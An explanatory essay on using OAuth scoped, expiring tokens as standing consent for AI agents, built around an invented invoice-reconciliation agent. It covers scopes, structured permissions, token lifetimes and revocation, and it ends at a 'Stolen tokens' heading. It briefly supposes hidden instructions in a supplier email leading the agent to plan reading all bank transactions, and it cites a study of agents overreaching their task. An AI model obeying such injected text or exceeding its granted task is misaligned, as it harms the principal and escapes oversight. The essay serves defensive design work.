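# Scoped, Expiring Credentials as Standing Consent for AI Agents

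## Standing consent and the basics of OAuth

An AI agent is software that uses a language model to choose actions and then carries them out on outside services, for example by reading a mailbox or posting an entry in an accounting system. The person or organisation it acts for is its *principal*. A principal who wants an agent to work for weeks without asking before each step gives it *standing consent*, which is permission given once for a range of later actions.

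For a service to act on such a consent, the agent must present a credential, a piece of data that the service can check. On today's web, the credential is usually a token with a *scope* (a short text label for a kind of access) and an expiry time, after which services refuse it. Many of these tokens follow OAuth, a standard that lets a person give software access to an account without sharing the password.

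A person's consent usually involves more than a scope and an expiry date. People also care what the work is for, who sees the results and what happens if the facts change halfway through. A credential can enforce some of these conditions, only record others, and not represent the rest at all. The main open question about using credentials as standing consent is which conditions belong in each group.

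### Approving once or every time

The alternative to standing consent is to ask before every action, which lets the person see the actual recipient and amount. But South (2025), in *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a white paper for the OpenID Foundation (an industry body for login standards), describes a user with dozens of agents making thousands of decisions a day, and expects such a user to start approving requests by reflex. The person may also be absent. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) points out that one high-level task can set off a cascade of smaller actions across several services while the user is doing something else. South suggests that people instead approve a policy, or an intention in plain language, which software then turns into specific permissions.

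It is less clear whether standing rules make people safer. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated agent through a day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond the task, such as buying $12 of travel insurance or reading the user's bank transactions. One group approved or refused every action. Another group first set four standing rules, for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information, to "allow", "ask" or "never". The rules cut the number of prompts from 18 to 10.9 per person, but the group with rules blocked only about 40% of the overreaching actions, while the group that decided case by case blocked about 60%.

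Participants set 114 of the 140 rules to "ask", which puts the decision off, so this result is weaker evidence against standing consent than it first appears. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went through in this group, participants approved 133 when prompted. The 26 rules that settled something in advance covered 46 overreaching actions and stopped 31 of them. Those numbers are small, and the participants who chose firm rules may differ from the rest, so the numbers don't show that firm rules work better. They do suggest that Yan's result mostly reflects people's reluctance to commit themselves in advance, and only slightly reflects what happens once they have. Case-by-case approval isn't a safe baseline either, since the participants who used it still let through about 40% of what they should have stopped.

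*Options, Not Clicks* (2026) presents a more modest kind of standing consent. Its system, Conleash, remembers a user's approval of an actual tool call and reuses it for later calls within the same boundaries. In a study with 16 participants, reuse let 41.9% of the agent's tool calls through without a new approval request.

### Consent to uses that nobody can list yet

Medical researchers faced this problem earlier. Traditionally, a participant consents to one study after hearing about its aims and risks. Biobanks, which store tissue samples and health data for later research, don't fit that model. *Broad consent for biobanks is best* (Mikkelsen, Gjerris et al., 2019) notes that biobanks collect samples before anyone has thought of most of the studies that will use them, and that researchers may reuse the same samples dozens or hundreds of times a year.

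Wiertz and Boldt (2022), in *Evaluating models of consent in changing health research environments*, describe the main alternatives. Under *broad consent*, a participant agrees once to many future studies, knowing only their general aims and the rules they must follow. *Tiered consent* lets each participant choose how broad the permission is. *Enabling Demonstrated Consent for Biobanking with Blockchain and Generative AI* gives the example of a donor who agrees to all future cancer research but nothing else. *Dynamic consent* uses an online platform where participants can change their minds and researchers can send new requests.

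Dynamic consent has a technical side that resembles a credential. In *Dynamic consent*, Kaye, Whitley and colleagues (2014) wanted each participant's preferences to travel with the samples and data in machine-readable form, so that third parties would know what the participant had agreed to. But according to the review *From Donor to Discovery and Diagnosis*, dynamic consent exists largely at pilot scale, and broad consent is still the international default for research biobanks.

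Critics of broad consent object that a person can't give *informed* consent to a use that nobody has planned yet. Mikkelsen and colleagues reply that once the biobank has the sample, the remaining risks (such as leaks or research that offends the donor's values) depend more on how the biobank governs its collection than on any single study. They also want strong ethical review behind the consent. The same objection applies to an agent's principal, but the reply is weaker there because much of the risk in an agent's permission comes from individual actions, such as a payment to the wrong account. No ethics committee reviews each action first, so any such check has to be done by software.

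### Ana's six conditions

An invented example shows what such a consent might contain. Ana owns a small firm. She lets an agent reconcile the firm's supplier invoices, which means matching them against orders and payments and correcting small differences in the books, from 1 January to 31 March 2027. She sets six conditions:

1. Read only this quarter's invoices.
2. Post adjustments under $500 each.
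3. Stop on 31 March.
4. Send the summary only to her accountant.
5. Use supplier data only for reconciliation.
6. Ask first if a supplier's bank details have changed.

The limits on reading invoices and posting adjustments concern *access*, meaning which records the agent can see and what it can write. The stop date concerns *time*. "Only for reconciliation" concerns *purpose*, because it restricts what the agent may do with data it is allowed to read. The remaining two conditions, about the accountant and the bank details, concern *context*. Whether the agent complies with them depends on the circumstances when it acts, namely who is about to receive the summary and whether a fact has changed since Ana consented.

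The categories are a little rough. For example, "this quarter's invoices" involves dates, but they are the dates of the invoices, so the condition would still restrict the agent if Ana let it run for a year. All six are easy to state in plain English, but how to encode each one is a separate problem.

### One OAuth exchange, step by step

Before OAuth, Ana would have given the agent her password. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) lists the problems with this. The software gets far more access than it needs, the owner can't limit how long the access lasts, and the only way to cut off one program is to change the password, which cuts off all the others too. OAuth instead gives the program its own credential. In Hardt's example, a printing service fetches a user's photos from a photo-sharing site without learning her password.

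The standard defines four roles. Ana is the *resource owner*, the person who can grant access. The agent is the *client*. The *resource server* holds the data and performs the actions, in this case an online accounting service. The *authorization server* asks Ana for her approval and issues the tokens; the accounting company may run it itself or rely on a separate one. The usual exchange then goes like this:

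1. **Request.** The agent sends Ana's browser to the authorization server. The link carries the agent's identifier, the scopes it wants and an address for the browser to return to.
2. **Consent screen.** The authorization server signs Ana in, shows her what the agent is asking for, and lets her accept or refuse. It can also allow less than the agent asked for, in which case it has to tell the agent so.
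3. **Grant.** If Ana accepts, the server records her approval and sends her browser back to the agent with a one-time code. Hardt recommends that the code last ten minutes at most. (He uses "authorization grant" for the code itself. For standing consent the record behind it matters more, and engineers often call that record the grant.)
4. **Access token.** The agent sends the code straight to the authorization server, proves its own identity and receives an access token. It usually receives a refresh token as well. In Hardt's sample response the access token lasts 3,600 seconds, or one hour.
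5. **Use.** The agent presents the access token with each request to the accounting service, which checks the token and, if it is valid, serves the request.
6. **Refresh.** When the access token expires, the agent sends the refresh token to the authorization server and gets a new access token, with the same scope or a narrower one. The refresh token never goes to the accounting service.

Ana takes part only in the consent screen. After that, the agent can keep using and refreshing the token for as long as the grant and the refresh token remain valid, which turns an ordinary OAuth exchange into standing consent. Her single approval would let an agent working around the clock on one-hour tokens go through 2,160 of them in her quarter.

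*The OAuth 2.1 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, Parecki and Lodderstedt, 2025) is a draft successor to the 2012 standard. It adds protection against theft of the one-time code and keeps the same six steps. South reports that developers of the Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting agents to tools, have settled on OAuth 2.1.

### What is inside a token

Hardt's standard does not fix a format for access tokens. A token can be a meaningless string that the resource server looks up, or it can hold the information itself, with a signature to prevent tampering. Bertocci (2021), in *JSON Web Token (JWT) Profile for OAuth 2.0 Access Tokens*, standardised the signed kind. Decoded, a token for Ana's agent might look like this (the values are invented and the addresses shortened):

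```
{
  "iss": "login.books.example",
  "sub": "ana-4821",
  "aud": "api.books.example",
  "client_id": "invoice-agent",
  "scope": "invoices.read adjustments.write",
  "iat": 1799053200,
  "exp": 1799056800,
  "jti": "c91e07"
}
```

Each line is a *claim*, a named piece of information that the signature covers. The ones that matter most here are:

- `iss`, the issuer: the authorization server that created and signed the token.
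- `sub`, the subject: the person whose authority the agent is using. This is Ana. The agent appears only under `client_id`, and more elaborate delegation tokens name it more fully.
- `aud`, the audience: the service that should accept the token. Any other service has to reject it.
- `scope`: the kinds of access allowed. The authorization server makes up these labels, and they are too coarse for much of what Ana wants.
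- `exp`, the expiry time, in seconds since the start of 1970. Here it is 10:00 UTC on 4 January 2027, one hour after the time of issue in `iat`. It is the expiry of this one token, which is a different thing from the end of Ana's consent on 31 March.

Two other claims in the block are bookkeeping: `iat` is the time of issue, and `jti` is a unique identifier for the token.

Bertocci's standard is strict about how the accounting service must check most of this. The service verifies the signature, checks that the issuer is the one it expects and that the audience includes the service itself, and confirms that the expiry time hasn't passed, allowing a few minutes for differences between clocks. The standard is much looser about scope. The service should consider it together with "any other contextual information available", and the standard leaves the method to whoever builds the service. So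 two accounting services could receive the same `adjustments.write` label and allow quite different things. The agent can't help resolve this difference, because the standard forbids clients to read the contents of their access tokens.

Suppose that a supplier's bank details change at 09:20 on 4 January. The agent's token still passes every required check until 10:00, because a token's contents stay fixed once the server has issued it (Ibrahim and Li, 2026, *Overlaying Governance*). But an agent may hold a valid token and still lack the authority for a specific request, as Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) explain in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*. Ana wanted the agent to ask her first, but this token includes no such requirement for the accounting service to check.

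## Writing down what the agent may do

Ana's limits on reading invoices and posting adjustments should be the easiest of her six conditions to enforce, because the accounting service already holds the invoice dates and adjustment amounts they depend on. How much of these limits ends up in the token depends on the language the authorization server offers for describing permissions.

### Scope strings

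An agent's permissions are usually written as OAuth scopes. Hardt defines a scope value as a list of case-sensitive strings, separated by spaces and in any order. The strings can use any printable ASCII character except the space, the double quotation mark and the backslash. The definition covers little beyond this syntax. Each authorization server decides what its strings mean, so OAuth doesn't specify whether `invoices.read` includes draft invoices, attachments or a supplier's bank details.

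The standard's one rule about meaning is that each scope string adds access, so no string can subtract it. If Ana wanted the agent to read all invoices except those from her lawyer, the service would need to have already defined a string for exactly that set. A service could put a limit in the string itself, since `adjustments.write:under-500` is a legal scope string. But then it would have to define a string for every limit a customer might choose, or invent its own rules for reading numbers out of strings, and agents would have to learn each service's rules.

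In practice the labels tend to be short and broad. Surapani and colleagues list what `files.read` leaves out:

- the purpose of the task
- who may receive the contents
- which documents are relevant
- how many times the agent may use the permission
- any expiry tied to the end of the task

A scope such as `email.send` doesn't specify the recipient or limit the content of the message. *PAuth*, by Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, describes the problem as authorizing an operator when the user only wanted one operation. OAuth gives permission for the operator "transfer", while the user's task called for the operation "transfer $100 to Bob".

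Scopes can also overlap. Google publishes the scopes that authorize each method of 517 APIs (interfaces through which programs use a service). *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) explains that any one of the scopes listed for a method is enough, and that Google leaves the choice to the developer. Two agents that do the same job can therefore request different amounts of access, and both requests are valid under Google's rules.

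### Structured permissions

Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell (2023), in *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests*, added a parameter named `authorization_details` for requests that scopes handle badly, such as a transfer of 45 euros to one particular merchant. The agent sends a list of JSON objects, which are groups of named fields like the decoded token in the previous section. The standard defines these fields:

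- `type` is the kind of permission, such as starting a payment. It is the only compulsory field, and it determines which other fields the object may contain.
- `locations` are the servers where the agent wants to use the permission.
- `actions` are what it wants to do there, such as read or cancel.
- `datatypes` are the kinds of data it wants.
- `identifier` picks out one specific resource, such as a bank account.
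- `privileges` are levels of access, such as administrator.

None of these fields is for an amount or a date. The designers of each service have to add such fields themselves, so a spending limit, like a scope, can mean different things on different services. But the limit is now a separate value, so it can vary between users without requiring a new label.

Each action listed in an object applies to every data type listed in it. If Ana's agent asked for `read` and `create` on `invoices` and `adjustments` in one object, it would get all four combinations, including permission to create invoices. Someone could then trick the agent into adding a fake bill to the books. To avoid this, the agent has to send two objects, one for reading invoices and one for creating adjustments.

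Authorization servers must also check these requests more strictly. Hardt lets a server ignore part of a requested scope, but with `authorization_details` the server must reject any object that has an unknown type, an unknown field or an invalid value. This is safer for someone setting limits, because a limit the server doesn't recognise causes an error instead of being ignored.

After Ana approves, the authorization server has to give the accounting service the approved details, either inside the signed token or in its response when the service looks the token up. The accounting service then checks each request against them. Someone has to write that check and design a consent screen for each type of permission, which is a lot more work than defining a label.

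Servers also have trouble telling whether one object allows more than another. A person can see that a $300 ceiling is narrower than a $500 one, but Lodderstedt and colleagues provide no general method for comparing objects, so the server needs a specific rule for each type. The standard also doesn't define machine-readable descriptions of the types, so an agent can't discover how to fill in the fields for an unfamiliar service. *OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Signaling* (Zehavi, 2026) proposes adding such descriptions and a standard error for requests with insufficient details.

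### Ana's limits in both forms

As scopes, Ana's first two conditions become `invoices.read adjustments.write`. In structured form they might look like this (the types and the last field of each object are invented, since a real service would define its own):

```
[
  {
    "type": "invoice_access",
    "locations": ["api.books.example"],
    "actions": ["read"],
    "datatypes": ["invoices"],
    "invoice_date": {"from": "2027-01-01", "to": "2027-03-31"}
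  },
  {
    "type": "ledger_adjustment",
    "locations": ["api.books.example"],
    "actions": ["create"],
    "amount_below": {"currency": "USD", "value": "500.00"}
  }
]
```

The table shows which requests the accounting service would let through under each version, assuming that it gives the scopes their ordinary meaning.

| Request by the agent | Scopes | Structured form | What Ana wants |
|---|---|---|---|
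| Read an invoice from 2024 | Yes | No | No |
| Post a $4,000 adjustment | Yes | No | No |
| Post the same $300 adjustment twice | Yes | Yes | No |
| Read an invoice dated 30 December that arrived on 4 January | Yes | No | Unclear |
| Read the purchase order behind an invoice | No | No | Yes |

The structured form corrects the two most serious errors. It doesn't stop the duplicate, because the ceiling applies to each adjustment separately. For the same reason, the agent could split a $1,200 correction into three of $400. *Compromise Is Not Consequence* (2026) reports a pilot test in which a duplicate of a legitimate payment got through because of the same gap. To block duplicates, the service would need a running record of earlier actions, which a fixed token doesn't contain.

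The December invoice is a problem because Ana's own wording is ambiguous. "This quarter's invoices" could mean invoices dated, received or due this quarter, and the structured form requires someone to pick one. Finding this ambiguity early is useful, but the designer of the permission type is more likely to make the choice than Ana, who may never learn that there was one.

The purchase order is a case of *under-granting*, where the agent lacks access that its task requires. Neither version covers the orders and payments that the agent has to match invoices against, so it would soon get stuck. *Over-granting*, or giving access that the task doesn't require, is harder to notice because the agent works normally until something goes wrong. Ordinary testing therefore mostly turns up under-granting, which causes errors right away, and a developer who fixes errors as they appear will drift towards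 granting too much access.

### Permission for invoices that don't exist yet

When Ana gives her consent on 1 January, almost none of the quarter's invoices exist. Zhou and Zhang (2026) describe this general difficulty in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*. An agent's plan is often incomplete when the user delegates authority, because the agent may only find a resource or choose a tool after seeing intermediate results. The initial permission has to allow for this and still restrict what the agent does next.

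One option is to list every object. In a structured request, the agent can ask for access to bank accounts in general and let the user select particular accounts on the consent screen. The authorization server then fills in their identifiers. A list is precise and easy to check, but it only covers things that exist when the user approves it. Ana would have to approve February's invoices as they came in, so she would no longer be giving standing consent.

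The other option is to state limits that apply to every object. For example, the invoice must belong to Ana's firm and have a date in the quarter, and the adjustment must be under $500. Programmers use the word *invariant* for a condition that must always hold. The accounting service checks each request against these conditions, so new invoices don't need new approvals. The check is only as reliable as the data it uses. The accounting service records which firm an invoice belongs to, but the supplier writes the date on the invoice, so a supplier's typing error could let the agent act on an old invoice or block it from a new one. The date of arrival would be safer because the service sets it.

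Ana could also combine the two. Her suppliers change slowly, so she could list the ones she has in January and set limits for their invoices. If a new supplier sent an invoice in February, the agent would not have permission to read it and would have to ask her. That seems about right, since she would probably want to look at a bill from an unfamiliar company.

### Why agents ask for too much

Applications were requesting more access than they needed before AI agents existed. *Improving Google A2A Protocol* (2025) cites a finding by Dimova and colleagues that 18.5% of OAuth deployments on the web request unnecessary scopes. Agents add to the problem because their developers don't know in advance which tools the agents will use. Noyan writes in *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* that a company's agent typically gets a fixed set of credentials when it is configured, covering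 every tool its role might need for any task.

An agent can also have good reasons to request permissions early. Jia and Peng (2026), in *OAuth 2.0 Scope Aggregation for Multi-Step AI Agent Workflows*, propose that an agent work out the scopes for a whole workflow and request them together. Otherwise the user may face a new consent screen at each step, and the work can fail halfway because a permission is missing. The agent would request only the smallest set of scopes that covers the planned steps.

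Jia and Peng acknowledge two risks. The agent still holds the permissions for early steps while it carries out later ones, and users may approve a long list of permissions without understanding it. They recommend grouping the permissions by step on the consent screen and having the agent exchange its token for a narrower one after each step. The exchange suits a workflow that runs once, but Ana's agent would repeat the same steps all quarter. The next morning, it would need the permissions it had given up.

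Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, introduced a different remedy in 2026. According to InfoQ's *Cloudflare Adds Optional OAuth Scopes, Letting Developers Mark What Users May Decline* (2026), developers can mark some scopes as optional, and users can deselect those on the consent screen. Cloudflare's main example was servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), where agents tend to request permission for everything they might do. The marks show users which permissions they can remove without breaking the agent. But the developer decides which scopes are optional, so a developer who wants broad access can make all of them compulsory.

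MCP itself has moved towards asking for access when the agent needs it. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2025) lists this as a new feature of the November 2025 version, and Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) contains the current rules. If Ana's agent connected to the accounting service through MCP, the missing purchase order would lead to this exchange:

1. The agent requests the purchase order with its existing token.
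2. The service refuses with the error `insufficient_scope` and names the scope that the request needs, say `orders.read`.
3. The agent adds this scope to the ones it requested before, which gives `invoices.read adjustments.write orders.read`.
4. Ana sees a consent screen for the combined list. If she accepts, the agent gets a new token.
5. The agent tries the original request again, and gives up after a few failures.

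Combining scopes in step 3 is a recent fix. *MCP Scope Step-Up Authorization*, by the software company WunderGraph, describes a client program that replaced its old scopes with each new one instead of accumulating them. The server followed the security guidance and named only the scope that the current operation needed, so the client lost access that it needed for other operations, and the two programs ended up in an infinite loop.

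Combining scopes ends the loop, but permissions accumulate. The procedure has no step for giving a scope back, so by late March Ana's agent could hold every permission it had needed even once. The procedure also relies on Ana being available. If the agent discovers at 2 a.m. that it can't read purchase orders, the work has to wait until she wakes up.

The agent's first request can be too broad as well. If the service doesn't specify which scopes an operation needs, an agent following the MCP rules requests every scope on the service's published list. That list is supposed to contain only the scopes needed for basic functions, but if a service publishes its full catalogue there, the agent will request all of it.

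### Choosing permissions from a task description

Software might do better by working out the permissions from the task itself. Today's authorization servers generally can't do this, because they see the scopes that the agent requests but not what the user asked it to do. In El Helou, Troiani and colleagues (2025), in *Delegated Authorization for Agents Constrained to Semantic Task-to-Scope Matching*, a trusted intermediary program captures the user's original instruction and passes it to the authorization server. The server then checks each requested scope against it. They tested two ways of doing the check:

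- **Similarity matching.** A language model writes a description of the ideal tool for the task. The system converts this description and those of all available tools into vectors, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning, and finds the closest tool. It approves the agent's request only if the agent asked for that tool and the match is close enough.
- **Reasoning.** A language model receives the task and the description of the requested tool, and decides whether the tool is suitable.

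Similarity matching looks for one ideal tool, so it is a poor fit for tasks that need several. The reasoning method works without searching the whole catalogue, so it is easier to use with many tools.

To compare the methods, El Helou and colleagues built ASTRA, a synthetic dataset that pairs tasks with both suitable and unsuitable scopes, because existing datasets didn't include both. The project's repository, Outshift's *ASTRA*, sorts the tasks by whether they need one, two or three tools. The experiments showed some promise, but the limitations grew as tasks needed more scopes. That is discouraging for Ana, whose agent needs at least four kinds of access (reading invoices, orders and payments, and posting adjustments). El Helou and colleagues also point out that their approach tends to grant too little access, whereas ordinary access control tends to grant too much. If the model misses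 something the task requires, the agent can't finish.

Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *MiniScope*, keep the language model out of the permission decision. Their system works like this:

1. The agent submits a plan, which is a list of the tool calls it wants to make.
2. MiniScope groups the tools by the OAuth scopes that cover them, and treats a scope as more sensitive if it covers more tools.
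3. It finds the least sensitive set of scopes that covers the whole plan. This is an integer linear program, an optimisation problem with whole-number choices (here, whether to include each scope).
4. If the user hasn't granted those scopes yet, MiniScope asks for them.
5. MiniScope keeps the user's credentials away from the agent and blocks any call that the granted scopes don't cover.

Zhu and colleagues tested MiniScope on synthetic requests for ten real applications, including Gmail, Slack and Dropbox. As a baseline, they had language models choose the smallest set of permissions. Proprietary models reached 70–83% optimality and open-source models 20–34%, at an estimated extra cost of $0.063 per request. MiniScope added at most 7% to the agent's running time. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones would probably come closer to optimal. The solver also found six real connectors,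 which are ready-made links between AI assistants and outside services, with more access than they needed.

Those scores depend on what counts as optimal, and the number of tools is a crude measure of sensitivity. An agent can do more damage with one tool for sending payments than with ten for reading calendars. *Incomparable Minima* also notes that Zhu and colleagues don't discuss whether there is only one best answer. If two scopes both cover a call and neither includes the other, the choice between them depends on the weights someone assigned.

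I would also expect trouble from the plan.

MiniScope finds the smallest permission for what the agent plans to do, which may differ from what the user asked for. Suppose a supplier's email contained hidden instructions, and the agent responded by planning to read all of Ana's bank transactions. MiniScope would ask Ana to approve the least access needed for that plan. The authorization server in El Helou and colleagues' design has her original instruction, so it could catch the mismatch without asking her, though its reliability depends on its model. *Mission-Bound Authorization for OAuth 2.0* (McGuinness, 2026) goes further by having the agent submit the task instead of a list of scopes.

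Better selection also can't make up for coarse scopes. As Zhu and colleagues acknowledge, MiniScope doesn't prevent extra calls within a scope the user has granted. If Ana approved `adjustments.write`, a $4,000 adjustment would still go through.

Training may help agents choose narrower permissions for *subagents*, the agents they start to do part of a job. *From Procedures to Permissions* (2026) describes a main agent that divided the work of checking a reported boundary change among an image analyst, a survey analyst and a legal analyst. The trained model gave each subagent fewer tools and a smaller part of the workspace than the untrained model did, and the task still succeeded. This was a single example, and the subtasks were unusually easy to separate.

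Zhu and colleagues also simulated three months of Gmail use, the same length as Ana's consent. The confirmation rate ranged from 18% to 60% depending on the type of user, and the upper end is closer to case-by-case approval than to standing consent.

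## Setting how long the permission lasts and how it is withdrawn

Enforcing Ana's third condition, that the agent stops on 31 March, takes more than checking one date, because an ordinary OAuth setup has three different lifetimes and the `exp` claim covers only one of them.

### Three lifetimes

An access token lasts minutes or hours, and a refresh token often lasts much longer. The grant behind them ends when Ana withdraws it, or on a set date if the authorization server recorded one.

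The 2012 OAuth standard doesn't require an end date for the grant. *OAuth 2.0 Refresh Token and Authorization Expiration* (Watson, 2026) points out that the standard also has no binding rule on refresh tokens, which it only describes as "typically long-lasting". A server can therefore keep issuing five-minute access tokens for years because of one click, and someone who inspected only those tokens would think the setup was strict.

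Watson's draft would make the other two lifetimes visible. When the agent receives or uses a refresh token, the server would report two numbers. The first, `refresh_token_timeout`, is how long the agent may hold the refresh token without using it. The second, `authorization_expires_in`, is the time left until the grant ends. Refreshing restarts the first clock and leaves the second running, and no token may outlast the grant. With a seven-day timeout, Ana's agent would see these values:

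| Start of day | Refresh token timeout | Time left on the grant |
|---|---|---|
| 1 January | 7 days | 90 days |
| 1 February | 7 days | 59 days |
| 29 March | 3 days | 3 days |

If the agent broke down for eight days in February, its refresh token would expire and Ana would have to approve the agent again, even though her original permission had weeks left.

If the server sends only the timeout, the agent can't tell whether the grant has no end date or the server doesn't support that part of the draft. Each refresh token also has only one grant lifetime, although a person might want different lifetimes for different scopes. Watson recommends reporting the shortest. If Ana allowed reading until 31 March but posting only until 31 January, the agent would see the January date and might ask her to renew everything too early.

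Another draft, *OAuth Profile for Delegated AI Agent Authorization* (Kumar, 2026), adds that the consent screen must show the requested duration and that a refresh must not extend the grant. A server that followed both drafts could enforce Ana's date exactly, once someone had specified its time zone.

### How much can happen after Ana withdraws

Suppose Ana notices some strange adjustments and withdraws the grant at noon on 10 February. The authorization server will refuse the agent's next refresh. But the agent still holds an access token, and many services check only the token's signature and contents, without calling the authorization server, so they can't detect the withdrawal.

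A sample token in McGuinness's draft closely resembles Ana's case. It lasts 300 seconds, lets an agent read one quarter's invoices and write journal entries of up to $500, and needs no call back to the authorization server. McGuinness accepts that tokens issued before a withdrawal keep working until they expire.

If the agent posts 12 adjustments a minute, each worth up to $500, a five-minute token exposes Ana to up to 12 × $500 × 5 = $30,000 in adjustments after she withdraws permission. A one-hour token exposes her to up to $360,000. Allowing two minutes for clock differences would raise the $30,000 to $42,000.

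Short-lived tokens must be refreshed more often. An agent running continuously for 90 days would need up to 25,920 renewals with five-minute tokens, compared with 2,160 with one-hour tokens. Even the higher figure is only one small request every five minutes. Reliability is the larger problem, because a ten-minute authorization server outage would stop an agent that uses five-minute tokens.

These figures include only the adjustments made after Ana acts. If the agent had been posting bad adjustments at the same rate for a day before she looked, it could have made 17,280, worth up to $8.64 million. Switching from one-hour to five-minute tokens saves her at most $330,000, while noticing the problem an hour earlier saves up to $360,000. A cap on the running total would probably help more than either.

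### Ways of ending access early

Expiry and refusal to refresh need no contact with the accounting service. The other methods try to shorten the wait.

**Revocation** cancels a token before it expires. *OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013) standardised a request that the client sends to revoke its own tokens. It is meant for when a user logs out of or uninstalls a program, so that nobody can abuse the leftover tokens. Ana's agent could use it to give up its own access. If Ana no longer trusts the agent, she needs a page on the authorization server where she can withdraw the grant herself, and the standard leaves that page to each server. McGuinness requires some way for the person to withdraw a task's authority without holding any token, but doesn't define the request either.

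Servers are required to support revoking refresh tokens, but support for revoking access tokens is only recommended. If a server doesn't support the latter, revoking the refresh token leaves the current access token working. Even with full support, a revocation can take a while to reach all of a company's servers.

**Introspection** means that the accounting service asks the authorization server whether a token is still active. The service can store each answer for a while to reduce traffic, but a token revoked in the meantime will keep working until the stored answer expires (Richer, 2015, *OAuth 2.0 Token Introspection*). Services that handle sensitive data can ask every time instead. The standard reply for an inactive token gives no reason, which avoids leaking information but makes it hard for the service to explain the refusal. McGuinness lets the server tell authorised services whether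 the person's approval was revoked or had expired.

With **pushed signals**, one service notifies another when something changes. *OpenID Continuous Access Evaluation Profile 1.0* (Cappalli and Tulshibagwale, 2025) defines event types that let the receiving service reduce access. The profile is part of a broader framework, described in the OpenID Foundation's *Shared Signals Working Group* overview, in which services send events by push or pull. Pushing events avoids constant polling, but both companies have to set up the connection beforehand.

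*AAuth Protocol* (Hardt, 2026), which proposes an alternative to OAuth for agents, describes what happens when a revocation signal doesn't arrive. A *person server* represents the user and can call each service's revocation address, but a service might not have one or might not answer. The agent's tokens then still work at that service until they expire, which takes up to an hour for the usual kind and up to 24 hours for an agent's identity token that the service accepts directly. Hardt therefore advises anyone who needs immediate termination to issue shorter-lived tokens.

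The table compares the methods for Ana at the same 12 postings a minute. It leaves out clock tolerance and assumes the agent runs all quarter.

| Method | Longest delay | Possible postings in that time | Cost over the quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-hour tokens, then no refresh | 1 hour | $360,000 | 2,160 tokens |
| Five-minute tokens, then no refresh | 5 minutes | $30,000 | 25,920 tokens |
| Introspection, answers stored for a minute | 1 minute | $6,000 | About 129,600 lookups |
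| Introspection before every posting | Until the next posting | Almost nothing | About 1.56 million lookups |
| Pushed signal | Delivery time, or the token's remaining life if delivery fails | Varies | A connection between the companies |

The figure of 1.56 million lookups is for an agent that posts at full speed day and night. If the agent made 40 adjustments a day, checking each one would take 3,600 lookups in the quarter. It would be sensible to check the token locally when the agent reads an invoice and to check with the authorization server before each posting. The number of lookups matters more to an accounting company with millions of customers than to Ana.

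*Global Token Revocation* (Parecki, 2026) proposes a much broader tool that lets a security system request that all of a user's tokens be revoked and that the user log in again. That would suit a hijacked account, but if Ana only wanted to stop one agent, it would also disconnect all her other software on that server.

### Work already in the queue

Suppose the agent submits a batch of 600 adjustments at 11:58 for the accounting service to post overnight. The service checks the token and accepts the batch. Ana withdraws permission at noon, and that night the service posts up to $300,000 of adjustments anyway. Shorter-lived tokens and introspection don't help, because the token was valid the only time the service checked it.

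To stop the batch, the service would have to record which grant each queued item came from and recheck that grant before posting the item. Ordinary token checks don't cover this. McGuinness notes that withdrawal doesn't undo completed actions, so adjustments that have already gone through must be reversed separately.

Stopping the agent instantly can also do damage. Some corrections need two entries, and if the service cut the agent off between them, Ana's books would no longer balance. The service would do better to finish a correction it has started and refuse new ones.

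### When the work finishes early

The agent might finish reconciling on 20 March, 11 days before its permission ends. It would no longer need the access, but anyone who stole its credential could still use it until the permission ended.

In Hardt's AAuth, the permission ends when the approved task, called a mission, ends. When the agent reports that it has finished, it sends a summary of what it did. The person can accept the summary, which ends the mission, or ask questions, which keeps it open. This lets Ana object if the agent has overlooked some invoices.

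But if Ana never answers, the mission stays open. An end date is optional in AAuth, and a mission without one lasts until someone completes or revokes it. Completion therefore works best alongside an end date. McGuinness's core draft has no completed state, so when a task finishes early, the permission lasts until someone revokes it or its end date arrives.

### Pausing or ending

On 10 February, Ana may want to pause the agent's permission for two days, rather than end it, while her accountant looks at the strange adjustments. The proposals differ on whether to support pausing.

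Hardt gives a mission only two states, active and terminated, and a terminated mission can't restart. His main reason is that the person server in AAuth can't send messages to the agent, so an agent in a suspended mission would have to keep asking whether it could continue, without knowing when to give up. AAuth already has a way to make an agent wait for a few minutes. For longer pauses, Hardt thinks it is cleaner to end the mission and approve a new one, which can take account of whatever caused the pause. The server still records why the old mission ended, for example because it was completed, revoked or replaced.

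McGuinness's core draft also has no way to pause a task. A task is active, revoked or expired, and the last two states are final. The draft does allow an optional extension to add a suspended state. Software must treat a task as inactive if it doesn't recognize the task's state, so an older program would block a suspended agent. The article *mission bound oauth profile* argues for giving the task its own lifecycle, because revoking a token or grant doesn't create a task that people can suspend, complete or replace. Canning (2026), in *Registration Lifecycle and Continuous Signalling for OAuth Clients*, includes a suspended state, but for a client's registration. Suspending the registration of a widely used agent could affect many customers at once.

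Hardt's argument is convincing for a short task, which is easy to start again, but weaker for a standing consent. Ana's agent can try again each working day until the grant's end date. A pause could simply mean refusing refreshes until Ana lifts it.

People may also be quicker to press "pause" than "end" because they can undo a pause if their suspicion turns out to be wrong. If Ana can only end the permission, she may let an agent she suspects keep running while she decides, and at 12 postings a minute, each hour of delay could cost up to $360,000.

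A pause, though, shouldn't move the end date. It also has to work with the refresh token's timeout, because an agent that can't refresh for eight days would lose a token with a seven-day limit, accidentally turning the pause into a termination. If Ana paused the agent because a supplier's details had changed, resuming the old permission unchanged might be a mistake, and Hardt's new approval is the better choice.

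### Stolen tokens

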